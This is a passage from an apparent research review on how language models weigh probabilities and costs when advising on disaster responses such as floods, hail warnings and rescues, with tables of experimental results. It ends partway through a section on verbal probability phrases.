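Six of the eight models had median tipping points between 58 and 62 in both versions, which is as close to 60 as the search could measure. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4.1 Fast never favoured the option with the lower average, Grok-4 did so once, and the other four models did so more often. The last two columns of the table cover only the numbers of people that came up in both versions.

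| Model | Median tipping point, average not stated | Median tipping point, average stated | Worse option favoured, average not stated | Worse option favoured, average stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 | 29.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 58 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 58 | 27.7% | 3.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was systematically cautious. When it had to work out the averages itself, its searches included six steps at which the safer option would have saved fewer people on average. At five of them, at least 40 of its 50 answers still favoured the safer option. At one of these steps, the riskier group had 86 people, so trying to rescue them would have saved about 34 people on average, compared with 24 for the safer option.

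The Gemini models' departures from the option that would save more people on average matter less. Nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's departures came from one step in the wildfire scenario, where it favoured the riskier option even though that option would have saved 1.6 fewer people on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had no steady preference and often gave different answers to the same question.

Stating the averages removed most of these choices in all four models. When the prompt left the averages out, the models may not have calculated them, or may have calculated them but given them little weight. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

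Many of the preferences were weak. The model split its points 4–3, the narrowest margin possible, in 59 per cent of all answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 99 per cent of its answers when the prompt left out the averages. A planner who asked only for a recommendation would not see how close the decision was.

To estimate how much chance affected the results, Cohen and colleagues resampled the 50 answers at each step 10,000 times and reran each search on the resampled answers. In 31 of the 48 searches, at least 95 per cent of the reruns ended at the original tipping point. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's two medians had a plausible range of 4 to 8 people, so it probably wasn't due to chance alone. The larger difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 could have been, since its range ran from 0 to 18. Resampling old answers is weaker evidence than asking the models again. The researchers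 repeated only one search in full, with Grok-4 in the earthquake scenario, and it ended at 62 both times.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes by the standard of expected lives saved. A commander could still defend its choices by pointing out that each person in Sector A has a better chance of rescue than each person in Sector B. The direction of its choices also fits the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the new models.

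None of this shows how advice changes with the likelihood of a hazard, because the disaster is already under way in every version and the chances of rescue never change. The commander also has to send help somewhere, so a model cannot recommend waiting.

### Changing only the likelihood

A direct test would describe the same flood several times and change only its stated probability. No published experiment seems to have done this with a language model, for a flood or any other disaster. It is therefore unknown how often models recommend protection at 10 or 30 per cent, or at what probability their advice typically switches. Several studies are similar, but each changes something else or leaves out the hazard.

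*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design to testing this question. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, with four versions of each that gave a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. In one scenario, a person considers investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". This design could show the probability at which advice changes, but the study was about wording, so they report how much the answers changed when they rephrased a probability, not how many models said "yes" at each level. The scenarios also differ from emergencies such as floods, because the stated probability is the chance that an action will succeed, whereas a flood can happen whether or not anyone acts.

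In their results, rephrasing the same probability changed the recommendation in 32 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of those changes were into or out of "uncertain". A flood experiment would therefore have to keep the wording fixed while varying the likelihood, because it could easily mistake one effect for the other. It would also have to allow "uncertain" as well as "evacuate" and "stay", or it would miss most of the changes, because a model may answer "uncertain" long before it reverses its advice.

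*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) presents a resident, such as a 42-year-old woman with two children at home, with a forecast of flooding in her neighbourhood within 24 hours and a choice to evacuate or stay. The experiment varies the resident but not the flood, and the warning gives no probability. Adding a probability to the warning and keeping the resident the same would provide much of the missing test.

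*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can apply a threshold to its own probability estimate. For the same patient, the prompt tells the model to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease if the probability that the patient has it is at least a given threshold, which is set at 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. A model that put the probability at 15 per cent should recommend screening at the first two thresholds but not at the others. Planners, by contrast, usually get a probability from a forecaster but are not given a threshold.

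*Neural underpinnings of ethical decisions in life and death dilemmas* describes an experiment on people that is a better template for testing language models. Firefighters and people without firefighting training saw a burning house with either one adult or a family of four inside. The screen showed the chance that the house would collapse and the chance that the victims would escape without help, each at 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent. A version for language models could keep the victims and their chance of escape the same and vary only the risk of collapse across these four levels, three of which are in the moderate range.

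Cohen and colleagues' search would also work if it adjusted the probability instead of the number of people. In the river town, evacuation costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, so the action threshold is 5 per cent. If a model recommended evacuation at 50 per cent, the search would try 25 per cent, then 12, 6 and 3. If the model still recommended evacuation at 6 per cent but not at 3, five questions, each repeated many times, would be enough to show that its advice switched near the threshold.

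### Do models under-weight moderate hazards?

Without such a test, the claim that language models give too little weight to moderately likely hazards is a hypothesis with only indirect support. Testing it against expected loss would also require figures for how much protection costs and how much loss it would prevent.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, treat any decision as incorrect if the prompt omits the cost of an error. In one of their cases, a model decides whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is above about 9 per cent. They then remove the cost of unnecessary support and add an irrelevant sentence about how long the support takes. The only answer they accept as correct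 gives the probability, names the missing cost and makes no decision. By this standard, a model told only that a flood had a 30 per cent chance would be wrong to recommend either waiting or evacuating.

That is too strict for most planners, who have to decide before the water arrives and often need only a rough idea of how bad each mistake would be. If the stated chance of a flood is *p*, waiting is right only when a needless evacuation is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as failing to evacuate before a flood.

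| Stated chance of a flood | Waiting is right only if a needless evacuation is more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 as bad as a missed flood |
| 10% | 1/9 as bad |
| 30% | 3/7 as bad |
| 50% | equally bad |

A model that recommends waiting when the chance of a flood is 30 per cent is implicitly judging how bad a needless evacuation is compared with a missed flood. At that probability, waiting is the better choice only if a needless evacuation is at least three-sevenths as bad. For a town with a good road out and a few hours' warning, it is far less bad than that, so the advice is wrong. The advice may be right for an intensive-care ward, where the move itself could kill several patients. If an experiment specifies neither the setting nor the harm each mistake would do, its results can't show whether the model gave the probability too little weight or reasonably guessed that evacuation would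 be harmful.

One medical prompt in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) states the probability that a patient has a condition but not how bad each kind of error would be. It first asks whether the model can make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. The same two questions would be useful in a flood scenario. The first would show whether the model noticed the missing information, and the second would still show which choice it favored.

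Cohen and colleagues' rescue problem avoids this difficulty because it gives every number the calculation needs. It also includes a moderate probability, a 40 per cent chance of rescue, so it can be used to check the curves fitted in the gambling experiments. With the exponent of 2.89 that Wang and colleagues estimated for GPT-5 Mini, a 60 per cent chance has a weight of 0.35 and a 40 per cent chance only 0.11. If every life counts equally, these weights imply that the model would favour the riskier rescue only when it could save at least about 129 people. Its tipping point was 62 in all six searches. The difference is probably because Wang and colleagues had told the model not to calculate. A planner who lets the model work through the numbers has little reason to expect such low weights.

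Claude Sonnet 4.6's tipping point of 74 is harder to interpret. The model may give a 40 per cent chance too little weight, or it may be averse to risk when lives are at stake. In a flood, underweighting the chance would lead it to wait too long, whereas risk aversion would lead it to evacuate early to avoid a possible disaster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair of probabilities cannot distinguish between these explanations.

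The evidence that looks most favourable to the claim concerns the size of a hazard, not its likelihood. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gave five models readings from indoor safety sensors and the limit for each. In 20 of the 60 scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. In one of these, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and chemical vapours were all at about 80 per cent of their limits. Workplace safety rules account for such combinations by adding the fractions together and treating a total above 1 as a concern, and here the total is about 3.2. Iqbal reports that the models typically described each reading as within the safe range and declared the room safe.

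This resembles the flaw that Taggart and Wilke found in warning schemes that check each category of severity separately without adding up the chances. It suggests that models may treat one side of a limit as dangerous and the other as safe. A planner who mentions an official trigger level for evacuation might get the same response to a river just below that level.

The scores are less convincing than Iqbal's description. When asked whether precautions were needed, DeepSeek scored 0.21 out of 1 when several readings were high and 0.22 when one had actually exceeded its limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to zero on both. Iqbal acknowledges that the marking was so strict that correct answers often received no marks, so these scores cannot show that the models were especially bad at combined hazards. DeepSeek also received 59 per cent of the marks for recommending suitable actions in the combined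 cases, which is hard to reconcile with a complete failure to react. The adding rule is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, and the substances in this mixture may not. The models were also fairly old or small: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and versions of DeepSeek and Kimi.

Other indirect evidence suggests that models adjust too little to changes in probability, without a consistent bias towards waiting. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) told small open models the probability that an answer was correct and tested whether they would give the answer or withhold it. A scoring rule set the minimum probability for answering. When that minimum rose by 40 percentage points, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 began to answer rose by only 7 to 31 points, and for Tulu 3 it fell. A model that responded this way to flood risk would give similar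 advice over a wide range of probabilities, so it might recommend evacuation too readily at 2 per cent and too reluctantly at 30. But answering quiz questions is very different from advising on an evacuation, and these models are much weaker than those a planner would normally use.

### Predicting residents is not advising them

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from three American wildfires, the Carr fire of 2018, the Kincade fire of 2019 and the Marshall fire of 2021, to predict who had evacuated. Such predictions could help emergency managers anticipate traffic and allocate resources. One model tended to give middling scores for risk, but these were predictions of how residents had felt, so they do not clearly support the claim about moderate hazards.

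Their system, FLARE, first uses a language model to describe how a resident saw the threat of injury or death, and then how they saw the risk to their home and neighbourhood, based on their survey answers. The model rates both perceptions from 1 to 5. It then combines them with outside information, such as whether the resident was under an evacuation order, to predict whether they left. During training, the system stores its wrong predictions with an explanation of each error, and uses the most similar ones when predicting new cases.

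On the combined surveys, FLARE predicted 89.5 per cent of decisions correctly with Claude 3.5 and 81.6 per cent with GPT-4o. GPT-4o without the added stages predicted 73.8 per cent correctly. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents had evacuated, so guessing "evacuated" every time would have been about as accurate as GPT-4o alone.

The model's ratings at the intermediate step were less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that it did better with residents whose scores were between 2 and 4 than with those at the extremes. It underestimated high scores, giving a 3 to about 80 per cent of the residents who had rated their risk at 5, and overestimated low ones, tending to give a 2 to people who had rated the threat at 1. Chen and colleagues think this needs correcting because extreme perceptions often drive decisions to leave or stay.

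Anyone guessing a stranger's fear from limited information makes smaller errors on average by staying near the middle of the scale, so middling predictions do not show that a model takes fires too lightly. The ratings were also unrelated to any stated likelihood, because all three fires had already happened and the prompts did not vary their probability.

Predictions and advice also have different standards of success. If a resident ignored an evacuation order when leaving would have been far safer, the correct prediction was that they would stay, but good advice would have been to leave. A model can therefore be excellent at one task and poor at the other. *InsurAgent* (2025) shows how hard prediction can be. Llama 3.3 70B could identify in general terms which factors influence people's decisions to buy flood insurance, but it failed to reproduce their behaviour when it played individual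 residents and estimated how likely each was to buy.

A planner may need both a prediction of how residents will respond and advice on whether to order an evacuation. Suppose the river town orders an evacuation and a model correctly predicts that only 70 per cent of residents will leave. If the loss prevented is proportional to the number who leave, the order prevents 14 units of loss instead of 20. If the order still costs 1 unit, the likelihood of harm needed to justify it rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. The planner can use the prediction to estimate what an order would achieve, but still has to decide whether to give it.

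## Can models turn a probability and its costs into the right protective action?

To advise on a warning, a model has to estimate the probability of the hazard or accept the one in the prompt, understand how bad a false alarm or a miss would be, and choose the action that follows from both. Bad advice looks the same whichever step failed, but the remedy differs. A better forecast helps a model that misjudged the probability, but not one that ignores the probability when choosing an action.

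A belief–action gap is a mismatch between the probability a model reports and the action it recommends. "Belief" here can simply mean that reported probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds the word useful for highly capable models because a degree of belief inferred from some of their answers helps predict their other answers.

### A sound probability and the wrong action

Suppose the true chance of damaging hail is 32 per cent. A needless warning means a loss of 2 units, a missed hailstorm means a loss of 8, and a correct decision means no loss. The action threshold is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent, so the forecaster should warn. The average loss is 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 units with a warning and 0.32 × 8 = 2.56 units without one.

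A model estimates the chance of hail at 30 per cent, which is close to the truth and well above the threshold for a warning. It then advises against a warning, perhaps because hail will probably not come. That advice would suit a threshold of 50 per cent, but here it raises the average loss by 1.2 units, and a more accurate probability would not have helped.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide such losses into two parts. (This is a different team from the one that ran the drone test.) They work out which action would be best if the model's stated probability were correct, and use it as a halfway point:

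$$\underbrace{L(\hat a)-L(a^*)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{L(a_{\hat p})-L(a^*)}_{\text{from the probability}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a)-L(a_{\hat p})}_{\text{from the choice}}$$

*L* is the average loss at the true probability, *a\** is the best action, *a* with the subscript *p̂* is the action that the stated probability implies, and *â* is the action the model chose. The formula gives these results for the hail example.

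| Stated chance | Advice | Loss from the probability | Loss from the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Warn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Do not warn | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | Do not warn | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | Warn | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

A model that states 10 per cent and stays silent has no belief–action gap, but its advice is just as harmful as the advice from the model with the sound probability. If it warns despite stating 10 per cent, it gives the right advice because its two errors cancel out. Anyone who checked only the final advice would miss both errors and might trust the stated probability next time.

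### The Denver hail experiment

To measure these losses, Sun and colleagues took cases with a known true probability from HailFinder, a statistical network that experts designed to forecast severe weather. It calculates an exact chance of significant or severe hail from seven atmospheric conditions. The researchers turned these conditions into short descriptions of the weather over the mountains and plains, and tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 of them.

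The experiment used three prompts. The belief prompt describes the weather and asks for the probability of significant or severe hail in the Denver warning area, without mentioning costs. The follow-up decision prompt comes next in the same conversation, so the model can see the probability it has just stated. It gives the costs of a false alarm and a miss and asks whether to issue a warning. The direct decision prompt gives the weather and the costs in a new conversation and asks for the same decision, without asking for a probability. The two costs always add up to 10, in nine combinations that put the threshold for issuing a warning between 10 and 90 per cent.

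Qwen3-8B made errors in both its probabilities and its choices. When it decided in a separate conversation, most of the loss came from its probabilities. The loss from its choices shrank, though not to zero, when it could see its own probability while deciding. Asking for a probability before a decision is therefore an easy partial remedy, but it cannot correct a bad estimate.

Sun and colleagues tabulate how much training reduced the errors but not how large they were at the start, which must have been at least the size of the reduction. Training cut the average squared error of the stated probabilities by up to 0.137, so the original estimates in that case must typically have been wrong by about 37 percentage points or more. It cut the loss from direct decisions by up to 18 per cent of the worst loss a wrong choice could cause, so the original loss in that case must have been at least 18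 per cent of the worst possible.

How much of the loss came from the model's forecasts and how much from its choices depended on the task. When the same model read clinical notes and decided whether to investigate a possible infection, its choices accounted for more of the loss than in the hail task. Supplying a good forecast would therefore remove most of the loss in a case like the hail task, but much less in a case like the clinical one.

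The proposed remedy was further training, in four versions that rewarded different things. The researchers repeated this training with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the change in average loss on the hail task, in percentage points of the worst possible loss. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What the training rewarded | Qwen, direct decision | Qwen, decision after a stated probability | Llama, direct decision | Llama, decision after a stated probability |
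|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −2.4 | −11.1 | +22.8 | +4.2 |
| Good decisions | −18.4 | −3.2 | −12.6 | −1.0 |
| Both, in separate questions | −15.9 | −12.3 | −11.4 | −6.2 |
| An accurate probability, then an action that matches it | −0.8 | −12.2 | +1.1 | +3.4 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities made Qwen's estimates much better but barely improved its direct decisions. The loss from its probabilities fell by 12.5 points, but the loss from its choices rose by 10.1, which offset most of the benefit. Rewarding good decisions greatly improved its warnings but hardly changed its stated probabilities, and the two agreed less often than before, though closer agreement is only worthwhile if the probabilities are accurate.

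Sun and colleagues conclude that the effects on Llama were broadly consistent with those on Qwen. For hail, this is true only of the two versions that rewarded good decisions directly. Training Llama to match its actions to its probabilities made its warnings slightly worse. The 22.8-point rise may be partly due to an error in the table. It lists very different improvements in the same model's probabilities for the two formats, even though both used the same belief prompt.

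### When the probability is already known

A planner usually has a forecast, so a model's ability to use a given probability matters more than its ability to estimate one. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on an artificial task. The model saw a table of past cases, each with a few yes-or-no features and an outcome. It had to estimate the chance of that outcome in a new case and choose an action under the same nine pairs of costs. In one version, they removed the past cases and gave the model the probability it had stated earlier. The table shows how often the model chose the action that its stated probability implied.

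| How the model received the question | With medium reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and decision in separate conversations | 98.4% | 87.0% |
| Decision after stating the probability | 99.8% | 89.9% |
| Probability supplied, past cases removed | 100% | 87.7% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no errors once the probability was in the prompt. The few mismatches in separate conversations probably arose because the model used a slightly different probability when it decided. Without reasoning, it got about one in eight decisions wrong even when the prompt contained all the necessary information. These errors seem to come from the calculation, although the model may also not have fully relied on the probability in the prompt.

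Other models differed in how much they needed to reason. On the hardest version of the task, reasoning cut GPT-5.4 Mini's loss from 4.3 per cent of the worst possible loss to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 3.4 to 0.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than 1 per cent with or without reasoning. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions in a very different task. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a maze drawn in text. Their measure of the gap, inferred from the model's internal activity and its moves, fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after it reasoned.

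Across the nine pairs of costs, as the cost of a false alarm rises relative to that of a miss, the advice should change from warning to not warning once and never change back. GPT-5.5 with reasoning always followed this pattern. Without reasoning, it did so in 82 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 71 per cent of cases on the easiest version and 45 per cent on the hardest. With a model that breaks this pattern, slightly raising the cost of a needless evacuation could change the advice from "stay" to "evacuate".

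### The costs that a model's choices imply

When a prompt leaves out the costs, the probability at which a model's advice switches shows how it is implicitly weighing the two mistakes.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, published in May 2026, develops this idea into a method and applies it to four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic. The model first estimates the probability *p* that a patient has the condition. In a separate conversation it diagnoses the condition, rules it out or defers the decision. A diagnosis has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, ruling the condition out has one of *p* times the cost of a miss, and deferral has a fixed cost. The researchers then find the costs that make the model's actual choices most likely, on the assumption that it usually, but not always, picks the cheapest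 action:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\ell(a')}}$$

Here *ℓ(a)* is the expected loss from action *a*. The method gives only ratios, such as how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but these are enough to set a threshold for acting.

They also asked each model directly what the costs should be. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probability, implied the action the model chose.

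| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

When asked, models tended to rate a miss as much worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. Asking again about a particular patient did not reliably make these ratings more accurate, and it made DeepSeek-R1's less accurate. A planner who asks a model how it weighs lives against disruption may therefore get an answer that doesn't match the model's advice.

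The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same choices they then used as the test. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral easily explains without revealing much about how they weigh the two mistakes. Llama's inferred costs beat its reported ones by only 6.5 percentage points, a small margin given these advantages.

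Adding a probability to the prompt changed the models' estimates and also made the models more decisive, as though the cost of deferring had risen. When the researchers predicted the benefit of supplying the true probability by assuming that the implied costs would stay the same, their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they used the costs implied by the new choices. In a flood, a model that would have suggested consulting the river authority might instead recommend staying or evacuating simply because the prompt contains a number.

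When the costs were stated, the implied costs usually moved towards them, but often stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, the implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

### Raising the penalty for a mistake

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, changed the stakes and left the likelihood alone. They gave models the same multiple-choice exam questions under different scoring rules, which stated the points for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, with zero for declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, a model should answer only if it is more than 89 per cent sure. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, even a random guess among the four options is worthwhile.

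The probability that justifies protective action depends on the stakes, so a model that ignored them would give the same advice for a nursing home as for an empty car park if each faced a 10 per cent chance of the hazard.

Models responded weakly to the payoffs. In the most extreme setting, a right answer scored nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so they should have declined every question. They declined only 6 to 42 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a bare gamble that had the same payoffs, the models declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They could evaluate the bet, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question and judging how likely they were to be right.

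Splitting the task into three prompts helped when the penalty for errors was high. The model answered the question in the first prompt, estimated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to submit the answer in the third. With the penalty of 8, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. A model that declined every question would still have done better, with a score of zero. When the penalty was low, splitting the task reduced scores slightly, because the models declined questions that were worth guessing on.

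The six main models in these tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Wu and colleagues also tried two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which needed the separate prompts just as much. Later work found the same weakness in newer models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as effectively blind to penalties stated in a prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for right ones. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent sure. The models almost never declined to answer at any penalty, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding changed very little.

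The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning's from −0.61 to −0.03, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Declining every question would again have scored zero, so the correct threshold did not fully make up for the models' overconfidence. Wang and colleagues stress that models fail to act on useful information about their own uncertainty, but much of that information was also wrong on this exam, where stated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points.

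Other results are more favourable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences what models do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, however, all four scored worse than a model that always declined.

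The same paper's experiments with small open models show that an observer can easily mistake caution for attention to the stakes. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the share by less than one percentage point. A disaster prompt that offers "uncertain" as an answer might likewise produce cautious advice unrelated to the possible harm.

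The form of the question probably explains much of the difference between these failures and GPT-5.5's perfect score with a supplied probability. GPT-5.5 only had to choose an action, whereas the models in the penalty tests also had to solve a problem and judge their own solution. Qwen3-14B showed the same contrast in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. It responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share it declined by only 3.4 percentage points.

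A planner who gives a model the forecast and both costs, and asks only whether to evacuate, is therefore setting the easier task. Asking for a complete flood plan, in which evacuation is one of many decisions, is more like the harder task, although none of these experiments tested such a plan.

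## Does it matter how the likelihood is worded?

A planner could describe the same flood risk to a model as "a 1 per cent chance each year", "a 100-year flood", "a 26 per cent chance over 30 years" or "very unlikely". Good advice can depend on the period the planner has in mind, but it should not depend on which description the planner uses. A change in advice caused by wording alone is called a framing effect.

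### One flood, several numbers

In the 1960s the US government based its national flood insurance programme on the flood whose flow has a 1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year. According to the US Geological Survey poster *100-Year Flood* (2010), a house exposed to this flood has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

The house has a 99 per cent chance of staying dry in any one year. If the years are independent, its chance of staying dry for 30 years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood is the remainder:

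$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$$

| Period | Chance of at least one flood |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% |
| 30 years | 26% |
| 100 years | 63% |

If the boundary between low and moderate risk is 10 per cent, the same flood is a low risk over ten years and a moderate one over 30. Anyone who claims that models under-weight moderate risks therefore has to state the period. FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a page from the US flood insurance programme, gives homeowners the 30-year figure, rounded to 1 in 4.

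The planning period should change the advice when it changes what a measure can achieve. Suppose each flood costs the river town 20 units. The average loss is 0.2 units a year, or 6 units over 30 years. (Multiplying 20 by 26 per cent gives only 5.2, because it counts a period with two floods as if it had one.) Leaving interest aside, a barrier that costs 4 units, lasts 30 years and stops every such flood is worth building. Hiring pumps to do the same job for 0.25 units a year is not worthwhile, because they would save only 0.2 units a year. The answer is the same over 30 years, when the pumps would cost 7.5 units and save 6.

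Both verdicts hold whether the prompt gives the annual or the 30-year probability. They go wrong only if someone compares costs and losses over different periods. The barrier looks twenty times too expensive when compared with one year's average loss, and one year's pump hire looks like a bargain when compared with 30 years' losses.

The period matters even more for an evacuation. A 26 per cent chance of a flood over 30 years is no reason to leave today, because the chance in an average three-day period is about 1 in 12,000. The same 26 per cent chance over the next three days is five times the river town's action threshold. A tenant who will move out in two years faces a 2 per cent chance of a flood in that time and can reasonably do less than a neighbour who has just taken out a mortgage.

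The phrase "100-year flood" can also mislead people about timing. USGS's *Floods* explains that such a flood doesn't make another one less likely soon afterwards. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. A model should therefore not give more relaxed advice to a planner who mentions that the town had its 100-year flood last year. The flood could even justify more caution, because hydrologists estimate these probabilities from past records, and a very large flood can change the estimate. Dams and new buildings can change it too, so the 26 per cent figure holds only if the annual chance stays at 1 per cent.

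Even the term USGS prefers, annual exceedance probability, is easy to misread. A flood with an annual exceedance probability of 0.2 has a 20 per cent chance of occurring each year, while one at 0.2 per cent is the "500-year flood". A planner who drops "per cent" when copying the figure from a report overstates the flood's probability a hundredfold. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models make these mistakes about periods and units when they give advice.

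### Words in place of numbers

Researchers know more about how models interpret words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and repeated each question ten times. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models such as Llama 3 8B. They compared the models' answers with human figures from a review of 20 studies.

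On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they nearly always gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the obvious values. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that different people use the word for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent, so a planner who writes that a flood is "possible" tells the model little about how likely it is.

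The models also tended to assign higher numbers than people to both "likely" and "unlikely". The gap was about 2 percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive. If a planner describes a flood as unlikely, the model may assign it a slightly higher chance than the planner meant, which would make its advice more cautious. The planner may also feel safer than they should if the model describes a flood as unlikely, because they may read the word as a lower chance than the model assigns to it.

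In a second test, the researchers gave each model a number and asked for a word that described it, then asked separately what number the word stood for. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would have been wrong by about 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse than that. Even an error of GPT-5.5's average size could move a 2 per cent chance of flooding past the river town's 5 per cent threshold, although its errors may be smaller for rare events than across the whole scale.

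Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to the figures people gave. It also led to errors in some models. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50 per cent, and in one case 90 per cent.

These tests used the words on their own, whereas a planner uses them about a particular hazard. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was more common or its consequences were more severe. Similarly, Petridis and colleagues discuss work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave an expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. The effect was much larger than in people. A model could therefore interpret "flooding is unlikely" differently in a prompt about a town known for its floods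 than in one about a town on a hill.

### Choosing a phrase for a catastrophic flood

In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested the opposite translation, from numbers to words, in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, on topics that included floods. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting system, and had them choose one of seven phrases for each list, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each list clustered around a central value, which ranged from 5 to 95 per cent in steps of 10.

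The prompts used these numbers in six contexts. Three counted as high stakes: catastrophic floods in a region next year, a patient's cancer, and a severe allergic reaction to a drug. Gambling counted as medium stakes, and restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights counted as low. The researchers ran each case ten times at each of ten randomness settings for the model's answers.

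Consistency is the share of pairs of repeated answers that matched. Calibration measures whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities:

$$\text{calibration}=\frac{J}{J_{\max}}\times\frac{\ln k}{\ln 7}$$

Here *J*<sub>max</sub> is the number of pairs of cases that the model described with different phrases. *J* is the number of those pairs in which the model used the stronger phrase for the case with the higher probability, with ties counting as half. The second fraction lowers the score of a model that used only *k* of the seven phrases.

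| Model | Calibration | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 |
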